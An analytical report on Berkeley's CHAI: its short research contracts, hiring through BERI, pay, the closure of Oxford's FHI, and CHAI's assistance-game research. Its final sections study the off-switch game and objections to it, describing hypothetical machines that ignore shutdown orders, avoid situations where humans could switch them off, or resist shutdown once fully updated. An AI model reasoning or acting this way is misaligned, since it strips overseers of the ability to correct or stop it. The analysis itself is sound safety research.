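CHAI's recent advertisements offer little more than the minimum the contracts normally allow. The assistant specialist and research scientist jobs were each for 12 months. *CHAI Research Fellow (PhD Students)* offered two years of funding with a possible third, which matches the normal minimum terms for a first postdoctoral appointment and a renewal. CHAI's terms are not unusually short. UC Berkeley (2025) also offered two years, with an extension dependent on performance and funding, for a postdoc in the department lab of Emma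 Pierson, who is on CHAI's faculty list.

Such terms leave little time for a project that may fail. A postdoc who starts in September 2026 and wants to become a professor in September 2028 will usually have to apply in the autumn of 2027, with about a year of new work to show. A safe project that produces a paper within that year helps the application more than an unfinished proof, however important. Time in earlier posts also counts toward the normal limit, so Khanh Nguyen, who spent a year as a postdoc at Princeton before he joined CHAI, had at most four years left.

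A doctoral student may have a better chance to work on one hard problem than the scientist who mentors her. If her doctorate takes six years, she has a recognized place at the university throughout, even if her funding changes, while the scientist has to win several renewals to stay that long.

Some short contracts do get renewed. Karthika Mohan was a postdoc at CHAI from 2017 to 2021. Russell's 2022 report already described Critch as a research scientist in its account of events in 2020 and 2021, and Stray was still on the list more than four years after joining full-time. If the list is correct about Critch and Stray, short contracts have not prevented long stays. But these people may have stayed because they were unusually successful or had other income, and Critch's part-time position is weak evidence about full-time jobs.

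Under the rules, the university can give associate and full professional researchers more security by appointing them without an end date if it reasonably expects long-term funding. These appointments do not carry tenure, and the university can still end them for lack of money. An endowment would make it reasonable to expect long-term funding, but a five-year gift might not, especially in its last two years.

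A donor who wanted long theoretical work could therefore pay for longer appointments within the existing rules. But the center would commit more of its money before knowing whether a scientist was productive. With one-year jobs, the center can decide not to keep a scientist at little cost, and the scientist bears most of the risk.

### How BERI hired people for CHAI

The university's job series were designed for research, but a small center also needs a website, an events organizer and occasional software. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help, so the grant went to an outside charity, BERI, to hire such people. BERI had already provided CHAI with web development and event coordination. The grant would pay for contractors and part-time employees, perhaps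 including engineers and illustrators, and for the BERI staff who managed them.

| Date | Open Philanthropy's award to BERI | People it was meant to support |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | Contractors, part-time employees and BERI's core staff |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning research engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 over two years | Machine learning researchers for one year, with other support for CHAI for two |
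| After February 2022 | $500,000 over two years | Interns, including their software and computing |

Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2019) dates the $250,000 grant to January 2019. According to Open Philanthropy, BERI could hire the engineers temporarily or permanently, and conversations with professors and students had suggested that more engineering help would speed up CHAI's research. If an engineer cost $150,000 a year with taxes and benefits, the grant would have paid for one engineer for 20 months, which is enough to help with a few projects but hardly enough for a permanent engineering team.

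A separate Open Philanthropy award of $1,126,160, mostly for a computer cluster, included money for BERI to hire a part-time system administrator. The job is an example of technical work that a center needs but that does not fit an academic research series.

*CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* lists pay of $5,000 a month for work in Berkeley or $3,500 a month for remote work, typically for 12 to 16 weeks. An internship at the higher rate costs about $14,000 to $18,500, so the $500,000 intern award could have paid for roughly 27 to 36 internships over two years if none of it went to computing. CHAI's September 2026 list has 13 interns, about as many as one would expect in a program of that size.

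These records describe what Open Philanthropy intended to fund, but they do not list the people BERI hired or how long they worked. Wang and Wild may have been among the engineers paid through BERI, but Russell's report does not list their employer. The clearest case is Russell's assistant, J.P. Gonzales, a BERI employee who also helps CHAI with event planning and publicity.

Berkeley sometimes recruited quickly. It opened applications for the assistant specialist on September 4, 2025, planned its first review for September 19 and hoped the person would start in October. That is fast for a year-long job, but the same process would be cumbersome for two weeks of web design. BERI's value therefore probably went beyond avoiding delay, since it could also take on work that was too short or varied to justify a university appointment.

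UC's union contracts cover people the university employs, so a BERI engineer working alongside a Berkeley specialist would not have the specialist's pay scale or minimum appointment. This gap in rights may be growing. UAW 4811's *Staff Contract Highlights* describes a new agreement between UC and the union for research staff outside the academic series. The agreement ends the use of temporary contract jobs for these staff and provides at least 30 days' notice of a layoff, or pay instead. Career employees who are laid off can also choose between preference in rehiring and a week's severance pay for every year worked, up to 16 weeks. These terms are better for employees, but they may make a center that needs help for six months more inclined to ask BERI for it.

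BERI has since expanded far beyond CHAI. In the spring of 2026 it reported more than 115 collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants during 2025. One of its vacancies was for an assistant at the Princeton robotics laboratory of Jaime Fernández Fisac, a former member of CHAI. The job was ten hours a week for an initial six months, with an extension likely if fundraising succeeded. Paying staff through a charity can make hiring easier, but their jobs still depend on donations.

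BERI was looking for a deputy director to handle accounting, contracts, personnel and grants, a role it compared to five or six jobs at a larger organization. If one or two people in such roles left, many university labs could lose their administrative support at the same time.

### How the pay compares

The assistant specialist position at CHAI is the easiest Berkeley job to compare with others, because it required only a bachelor's degree and combined research with support work. BERI's assistant at Princeton would also support research and publications, and the job required some background in robotics or AI. The postdoc in Pierson's group required a doctorate.

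| Post | Employer | Advertised pay | Estimated pay in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant specialist, CHAI | Berkeley | $63,500–$70,700 | $65,700–$73,200 |
| Postdoc, Pierson's department group | Berkeley | Minimum of $69,073–$77,030 | Minimum of $71,500–$79,700 |
| Research assistant, Fisac's lab | BERI | $35–$50 an hour | $72,800–$104,000 if full-time |
| Assistant research scientist, CHAI | Berkeley | $124,200–$156,000 | $128,500–$161,500 |

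The Berkeley estimates include the 3.5 percent raises due in 2026, on the assumption that the advertised ranges came from the previous year's scales. The BERI estimate is based on 2,080 hours a year, although the job was for only ten hours a week.

On these figures, the assistant specialist job paid at most about $35 an hour, the bottom of the range at BERI, a nonprofit, but it was full-time for a year and came with access to the university's benefits. An intern at CHAI earns at a rate of $60,000 a year, slightly less than the lowest specialist salary.

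CHAI postdocs are paid on the same Berkeley scales as postdocs in department groups. CHAI's senior research job, assistant research scientist, was well paid by the standards of universities and small charities. Its lowest salary was about $49,000 above the top of the postdoc range, perhaps partly because professional researchers in engineering and economics have their own pay scale, which UC Santa Barbara describes. The job's salary range was also close to the $110,000 to $150,000 that BERI offered its deputy director.

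The nonprofits that compete most directly for such a scientist offer other advantages. FAR.AI accepts several years of research experience in place of a doctorate and, according to *Research Scientist*, lets people work remotely from most countries. But long-term theory is not necessarily safer there. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, says in *Research Engineer/Scientist* that it chooses neglected subjects and moves on when the rest of the field catches up. A researcher who wanted to spend a decade on one question might fit in badly, even with a permanent contract.

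AI companies are harder for CHAI to compete with. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruits engineers for research on supervising and controlling highly capable AI systems, a subject that overlaps with CHAI's. Leading AI companies generally pay far more than Berkeley for these skills and can offer access to their own models. Someone who chooses CHAI gains academic freedom but gives up much of that income, and the job may last only a year.

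University rules allow higher salaries. The union scales set minimum pay, and the university can add an "off-scale" amount when it needs to compete, though very large salaries need higher-level approval. CHAI's budget is a tighter limit. Six scientists at a hypothetical $400,000 each would use up the annual average of its 2021 grant before benefits, leaving nothing for students, postdocs or administrators.

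## What case histories show about how centers close, split off or last

On April 16, 2024, Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a center that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the risks from advanced AI. FHI had received its largest grant six years earlier but was never able to spend a large part of it. Its history shows that a university can stop a center from using money that a donor is willing to give, a danger that is hard to see in grant records or job advertisements.

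The fullest account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), the institute's final report. Anders Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough interviewed Bostrom, the institute's director, and several former staff. The chair of the faculty that housed FHI declined to speak to him, and the university answered his detailed questions with a general statement, so most of the evidence comes from FHI's side.

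### From three years' money to forty staff

In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it funded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for three years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He wanted researchers to work on large, neglected questions without having to teach.

At first FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and it took on work that outside funders wanted. The European Union paid for a project on the ethics of human enhancement, and the insurer Amlin later paid for research on the models insurers use to predict catastrophes. According to Sandberg, FHI sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay its bills and fit in with the academics around it.

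AI became a central subject after 2009, when Bostrom began a book about threats to human existence. Its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a best seller about machines more intelligent than people. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started a group on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI. The group eventually became FHI's largest team.

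The institute's funding changed just as much. Sandberg attributes 60 percent of its funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Oxford Martin School, which distributed James Martin's money, and 20 percent each to Amlin and private donors. This breakdown evidently leaves out research grants such as the European one. Open Philanthropy, also CHAI's largest funder, then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together the awards were more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in the institute's first 11 years.

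At its peak FHI had around 40 staff. It normally hired people for two or three years, because Oxford's rules made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. It offered an extension to only about 30 percent of them. Sandberg thinks this policy let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates. But it also meant that FHI had to keep hiring to stay the same size.

### The freeze and the closure

FHI's growth was already slowing because the faculty could process only a limited number of appointments. In 2020, the faculty barred the institute from fundraising and hiring. Ough writes that the hiring freeze began late that year and that the faculty occasionally relaxed it after negotiation.

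A hiring freeze is especially damaging to a group on short contracts. If FHI had started with 40 people on three-year contracts, extended the usual 30 percent and replaced nobody, it would have had 12 people left after three years. By June 2022, its actual headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. The freeze explains only part of that fall, because the governance team had left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organization.

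The faculty's rules also kept FHI from carrying out some individual projects. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the virus's spread, and he wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropist offered to fund the extension. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

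FHI asked Open Philanthropy to appeal to Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, for more autonomy. According to FHI staff, the appeal was badly received. Senior staff also discussed having a chief executive manage the institute while Bostrom continued to lead research. FHI also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded. Staff were reluctant to give up their Oxford connection, and they suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move to physics, although Ough reports no proof that it did.

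In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, because he expected a critic to publish it. He had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He apologized and repudiated the email. The university suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact colleagues or do any work for FHI. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

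The suspension left the institute without a director for about seven months. Ough heard that the university would not discuss FHI's future with the remaining staff, saying this was a matter for the director.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Because the contracts were short, which had earlier let Bostrom part with people who didn't fit, the faculty could close the institute without dismissing anyone. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer.

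### Why Oxford closed it

The university has said very little in public. A spokesperson told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that closing the institute was a "difficult decision" (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). The university told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research." Neither statement explains the freeze of 2020. Bostrom told Ough that the university privately gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

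That reason is close to what FHI's own staff believe. Sandberg describes a fast-moving institute inside a faculty with rigid rules and slow decisions. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior staff from other disciplines. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails, by an FHI administrator's count, to get the money into the institute's account.

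The faculty and the institute also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Open Philanthropy's money probably widened this gap. When FHI had little money, it had to produce research that other academics recognized. A large grant with few conditions let it pursue its own interests, which made it more productive by its own standards but less useful to its host.

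A lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation, though. FHI had enough money to pay for more administrators, but the freeze made it harder to hire them. When Tanya Singh, who had held several senior administrative jobs at the institute, left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. A faculty that wanted to keep FHI could presumably have let it hire the help it needed.

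FHI's neglect of its host helps to explain the faculty's unwillingness. Sandberg admits that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics" and made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford. This admission deserves more weight than his complaints about bureaucracy because it reflects badly on his own institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, has written that being uncooperative constantly harmed FHI.

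Many of the offenses were trivial. Staff used the wrong email service and traveled without filling in risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill. But someone in the faculty had to deal with each of these problems, and Bostrom did little to make up for them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a program for young researchers at FHI, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

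Staff gave a different explanation for the poor relations, saying they worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The £13.3 million grant and a new program that brought in junior researchers came the same year. Without the chair's account, it is unclear whether the change of chair mattered more than the institute's rapid growth.

Public controversy is the least convincing explanation of the freeze, because the main scandals came later. The faculty imposed the freeze in 2020, two years before FTX collapsed and embarrassed the effective altruists around FHI, and more than two years before Bostrom's email came out. Ough adds in his later book, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, that in a 2019 exercise to list the greatest threats to the institute, many FHI staff suggested trouble with the university's administration, and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze.

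The scandals may still have influenced the decision in late 2023 not to renew the contracts. The university told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with it, but a university that wanted to avoid a dispute would have said so even if it weren't true. The email did remove the director when the institute badly needed someone to negotiate for it.

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about how AI could help people flourish. Oxford therefore does not seem to have objected to big questions about AI as such. The faculty may have been tired of FHI's administration or of its publicity, and a new lab with new staff would fit either explanation.

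The evidence best fits an account in which FHI and its faculty were poorly matched, FHI's management made the problem worse, and a scandal then reduced the chance of a rescue. Better diplomacy might have kept the institute open longer, but it is less clear that any amount of it would have made a philosophy faculty comfortable with an institute of 40 people, most of whom were not philosophers.

### When the host will not let a center spend

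A university can stop a center from hiring with a donor's money by refusing to accept the gift, open an account, approve the job, appoint the candidate or issue the contract.

FHI's 2018 grant gives an idea of how much a refusal can limit a center's staffing. The £13.3 million would have paid 40 staff for about four years, assuming £80,000 a year per person including overheads, but the institute shrank.

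A center that loses its main funder can normally look for another, but FHI could not because the faculty had frozen its fundraising as well as its hiring. Having more donors would not have helped much, since they would all have had to pay through the same university. The share of a center's funding that comes from its largest donor therefore does not show how exposed the center is to its host university.

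The two kinds of failure also look different from outside. A center that is losing its funder usually has an expiring grant. But judged by its grants, FHI looked stronger than ever in 2018, two years before the freeze. Unfilled jobs and a falling headcount would have been better warnings, but they are harder to find, especially when a center can no longer update its website, as happened to FHI in 2022.

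A host can have good reasons to refuse money. It becomes the legal employer of people it may not have chosen, is responsible for their conduct, and has to deal with them when the gift runs out. A large grant also creates work for administrators whom the donor does not pay. The faculty may have seen £13.3 million for somebody else's research program as more of a burden than a benefit.

A donor could reduce the risk by settling some of these matters before paying. The agreement could set how many people the center may hire and how quickly, and let the donor move unspent money elsewhere if the host imposed a freeze. It could also include a payment for the host's administrative costs. Open Philanthropy appealed to the vice-chancellor after it had made the grant, when it had less to bargain with.

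Donors can also send some of the money through an outside charity, as CHAI's supporters do through BERI. A charity could probably have hired the software engineers for the COVID-19 project, but it could not have saved the institute's university jobs, which needed the faculty's consent whoever paid for them.

### Other centers in Oxford and elsewhere

FHI's governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an independent nonprofit. Sandberg writes that the team left to escape the philosophy faculty administration's restrictions, and that it has since had great success. FHI could have done the same, but its staff valued their place at Oxford. By the time FHI's position was plainly hopeless, it had lost many of the people who would have made an independent institute worth funding. The contrast suggests that a team should consider leaving while it still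 has staff and willing donors.

A center that leaves its university to become an independent nonprofit loses the university's name and direct access to its doctoral students. These losses probably matter less to a group that advises governments, as GovAI does, than to one that trains scientists, so GovAI's success does not show that an alignment center would do equally well outside a university.

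The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which belonged to the same faculty as FHI, is a harder case to interpret. It studied how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics. GPI states on its website that it opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, but gives no reason for closing. In both his article and his book, Ough presented it as the institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, perhaps because its work was more conventional.

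GPI had done much of what FHI failed to do to win academic respect. Its researchers published in leading philosophy and economics journals, and it ran a program that sent young economists on to universities such as Stanford and MIT. Its closure weakens the theory that conventional academic work is enough to protect a center. It does not show that the faculty was to blame, because the staff or the funders may have decided to stop.

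Open Philanthropy supported GPI in February 2023 and later recommended two more grants worth £2,395,000 (about $3.1 million). It paid them through both Oxford and a charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation, so GPI did not depend on the university to handle all its money. These grants show that Open Philanthropy was still supporting GPI in early 2023, but not whether it was willing to continue in 2025.

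GPI's leadership may have been a weakness, though there is no evidence that it contributed to the closure. The economist Eva Vivalt, who succeeded the founding director, Hilary Greaves, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was on leave from the University of Toronto and planned to return in the fall to teach. A director with a permanent job elsewhere takes less personal risk in accepting the post but can also leave it more easily.

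Cambridge has two centers with connections to FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 and became its founding executive director. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016. The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, resembles CHAI more closely. It studies how AI systems with different goals could cooperate, a mathematical subject that clearly belongs in a computing department.

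| Center | Host | Main known funder | Staff | Main work | Opening, and any known exit or closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Martin School, then Open Philanthropy | About 40 at its peak, mostly non-philosophers on short contracts | Philosophy and policy, with some alignment research | Opened 2005, closed April 2024 |
| GovAI | Oxford, as part of FHI | FHI's donors while at Oxford | Governance researchers | Policy | Began 2017, left Oxford 2021 |
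| GPI | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Open Philanthropy | Philosophers, economists and psychologists | Philosophy and economics, with a few alignment papers | Opened 2018, closed July 2025 |
| CSER | Cambridge | Several donors | Researchers from several disciplines | Policy and philosophy | Opened 2012 |
| Leverhulme Centre | Cambridge | Leverhulme Trust | Researchers from several disciplines | Philosophy and policy, with some technical AI research | Opened 2016 |
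| FOCAL | Carnegie Mellon, computer science | Private foundations | A professor, postdocs and students | Theory of cooperation, related to alignment | Opened in the early 2020s |
| CHAI | Berkeley, computing | Open Philanthropy | Professors, students, postdocs and a few scientists | Alignment | Opened 2016, still hiring in January 2026 |

CHAI is the only center in this table whose main work was alignment research from the beginning. Alignment researchers were a minority at FHI, which also studied pandemics, ethics and the distant future. GPI's contribution to alignment was largely four papers by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and his colleagues on how to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down. The closures at Oxford are therefore better evidence of how universities treat philosophers with unusual interests than of how they treat alignment researchers.

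These cases cannot show how often centers fail. All three Oxford groups had closed or left by August 2025, but they belonged to the same faculty, and GovAI had been part of FHI, so they are closer to one observation than to three. Dramatic closures are also better documented than centers that quietly get along with their hosts, because they attract journalists and lead to final reports.

The Oxford cases show that a center with plenty of money can fail, and roughly how. At FHI, more than three years passed between the freeze and the closure. During that time the most employable people could leave, and the remaining staff had less and less bargaining power.

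Survival is easy to misjudge in such a small group. Ough's 2025 book still listed GPI among the survivors, but GPI closed that July. For the same reason, the lack of exit dates in the table for the Cambridge centers and FOCAL is only weak evidence that they have had an easier time with their hosts.

### Why CHAI seems to have avoided Oxford's trouble

CHAI has not had a public dispute of this kind with Berkeley. The university advertised jobs at the center in September 2025 and January 2026, so it had not imposed a complete hiring freeze. Neither university has discussed why the two centers fared so differently, so any explanation is an inference from their circumstances.

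The most likely reason is that CHAI does what its host department already does. Stuart Russell is a tenured computer scientist, and most of CHAI's research is recognizable as computer science. His colleagues also raise outside money and employ postdocs, engineers and research scientists, so Berkeley can hire such people for CHAI using its existing job series and pay scales. FHI, by contrast, was asking a philosophy faculty to hire biologists and AI researchers.

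Russell's professorship probably also helps because he belongs to the department he has to deal with. His colleagues lead several of the center's research groups and would also be harmed by a dispute, which gives CHAI allies in the department. But a professor's title alone offers limited protection. Bostrom was a professor too, and it probably mattered more that he spent little time on relations with his faculty.

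A center's size may have mattered as much as its subject. FHI outgrew its faculty. CHAI has few staff and research fellows, so they are unlikely to overwhelm the administrators of a large computing department, even if they all need new contracts every year.

CHAI could also leave the hiring of outside engineers to BERI, whereas at FHI a plan to hire them became a problem for the university. Using BERI may have prevented many small conflicts like those that wore down FHI's relations with its faculty.

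CHAI may have had similar quarrels and kept them private. It would be unlikely to mention them in its progress reports. Much of what outsiders know about FHI's troubles came out only after it had closed and its staff no longer risked anything by talking.

CHAI's protection also depends heavily on Russell. If he retired and the department did not want to replace him with another alignment researcher, CHAI could have a donor but no professor willing to argue for its appointments. CHAI turned ten in 2026, whereas FHI was about 15 when the freeze began. At ten, FHI had recently produced a best seller and was about to receive the largest grants in its history.

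## What CHAI's research contributed

CHAI's best-known idea was published in June 2016, about two months before the center launched. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing exactly what she wants. Researchers now usually call this model an assistance game, and much of CHAI's later theory builds on it.

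People usually build an AI system by writing down an objective for it to pursue, and they often write down the wrong one. Russell's textbook describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up. In an assistance game, the machine's task is to give a person what she prefers, which it has to infer from her behavior because nobody writes down a final objective.

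### How an assistance game works

The game has two players, a human and a machine. Both receive the same reward on every turn, and its size depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, while the machine knows only how likely each possible set is. On each turn both players see the current situation and act, and each sees what the other did. Their actions, sometimes combined with chance, produce the next situation.

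The reward on each turn is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the human's and the machine's actions, and θ (theta) represents the human's preferences. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

Finding such a pair is extremely hard in most cooperative games with private information, because each player has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this makes the game equivalent to a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see θ. With 100 situations and ten possible sets of preferences, that problem has 1,000 hidden states. They also proved that the machine can act optimally without remembering the whole history, as long as it tracks the current situation and its probabilities for θ.

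The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach. In the paper's main example, she can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine watches her and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she ignores the machine, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The machine infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the machine infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50, which raises the overall total by about four points.

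A weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that estimates people's goals from their behavior, is that it assumes a person acts as if no machine were learning from her. A user who knows the machine is learning from her has good reason to act differently.

The team tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The machine did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that earned the most reward. Because the "humans" were also computer programs, the experiment shows that teaching helps if people teach roughly as the model predicts, but it doesn't show that people actually teach this way.

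The theory also assumed that the two players could agree on their strategies in advance, which the team admitted was infeasible in reality. Even with that assumption, only small games were practical to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a method that was exponentially faster and no longer required the human to be perfectly rational.

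The original paper did not need CHAI, which had not yet opened. Its acknowledgments list CHAI as a supporter, along with DARPA, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Deep Drive Center. The 2018 paper had six Berkeley authors and could also have come from a research group within a department.

The center deserves more credit for the follow-up work as a whole. By 2020 its researchers had studied people who are unsure of their own preferences, people who give unreliable rewards, and games with real human players. One professor's group could have written any one of these papers, but funding for many students probably made it easier to pursue so many versions of the same problem.

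### The off-switch game

In November 2016 the same four researchers used an assistance game to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, and their colleagues had already called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Their best solution made the machine indifferent to its off switch.

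In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a positive reason for a machine to leave its off switch working. Their machine can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine assigns an action a 70 percent chance of being worth +50 to the human and a 30 percent chance of being worth −80. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 80 = 11 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the action's true value and never makes a mistake, she allows it if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Deferring to her is then worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 on average, or 24 more than acting at once.

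If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 35(1 − e) − 24e, which simplifies to 35 − 59e. This is more than 11 when e is below 24/59, or about 0.41. The machine should therefore defer to someone who is wrong 40 percent of the time, but not 50 percent.

| Machine's belief about the action | Human error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
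| 70% chance of +50, 30% chance of −80 | 0% | 11 | 35 | Defer |
| 70% chance of +50, 30% chance of −80 | 10% | 11 | 29.1 | Defer |
| 70% chance of +50, 30% chance of −80 | 50% | 11 | 5.5 | Act |
| 99% chance of +50, 1% chance of −80 | 0% | 48.7 | 49.5 | Defer |
| 99% chance of +50, 1% chance of −80 | 10% | 48.7 | 44.5 | Act |
| Certain of +50 | 0% | 50 | 50 | No difference |
| Certain of +50 | 10% | 50 | 45 | Act |

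A machine that is certain of +50 gains nothing by deferring, and it loses if the human makes a mistake. Even at 99 percent confidence, the machine defers only if the human is wrong less than about 1.6 percent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which cannot hurt a decision-maker who uses it properly.

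Their model of human error is more realistic than a fixed error rate e, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 20, she wrongly stops the +50 action about 8 percent of the time but wrongly allows the −80 action only about 2 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 32.

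In the team's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. When it was more uncertain than that, it was more willing to defer but less helpful, especially if it had many actions to choose from, so making the machine as uncertain as possible is not a solution. There are also cases where a machine should not defer. In the team's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

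A second CHAI paper, *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), studied this trade-off more generally. In 2020, Russell concluded from it that economic pressure for efficiency tends to produce AI systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

The off-switch paper's acknowledgments list CHAI and Open Philanthropy first, followed by other funders including the National Science Foundation. But a department group could have produced the paper, since it was short and theoretical, its four authors already worked together, and it appeared less than three months after CHAI's launch.

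### When the machine's assumptions are wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct. Suppose a programming error makes the machine assign a 99 percent probability to an action being good when the correct figure is 70 percent, and the human is wrong 10 percent of the time. The machine calculates an expected value of 48.7 for acting and 44.5 for deferring, so it acts. With the correct probabilities, acting is worth only 11 and deferring 29.1. By acting, the machine loses about 18 points on average, and three times in ten it does serious harm that the human would have had a 90 percent chance of preventing.

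Carey made this objection in a MIRI-supported paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In his example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It expects either 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it.

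The disaster happens 5 percent of the time, when the machine is faulty and θ is 1. It lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the 1.45 points that all the other cases can add. An off switch does not help if the machine can ignore it. The human's order to shut down may lead the faulty machine to infer that θ is 1, but this only makes it rate the risky action higher.

Carey next supposed that the programmers had forced the machine to obey a shutdown order. The human could then earn 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the danger returned if the faulty machine could avoid situations where the human could press the switch. Rewarding the machine for shutting down didn't reliably fix this. If the reward was large, working machines shut down too. If the reward only made up for what the machine would lose, the machine's behavior could depend on whether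 avoiding the switch brought a tiny loss or a tiny gain.

Carey's example uses a wrong reward formula, but he pointed out that a wrong prior (the machine's starting probabilities) causes the same problem. He concluded that the off-switch theorem was no substitute for a working shutdown button.

MIRI researchers developed a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply to CHAI. A machine in the off-switch game defers because it can learn about the human's preferences from her decision. It could also learn about them in other ways, such as by watching her for a year. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from her decision to press the switch and has no further reason to defer. A machine that expects to reach this point may even resist being switched off earlier,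 so that it can finish learning and then act.

This does no harm if the machine has learned the right preferences, but if its way of learning was flawed, it is now confidently wrong and will resist correction. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. It has a reason to study people, but learning their favorite color would not make it give up the paperclips.

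Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed part of the problem in 2016. In their game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. They warned that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide whether to act.

These objections do not refute the theorem, but they greatly reduce the safety one can expect from it in practice. Instead of writing down exactly what people want, designers have to write a prior that gives the truth a reasonable probability and a rule that learns correctly from behavior. That is probably easier, since a broad prior can be wrong in many details and still lead to the right answer. But people need an off switch most when the designers have made an unforeseen mistake, and such a mistake could also make the machine ignore the switch.

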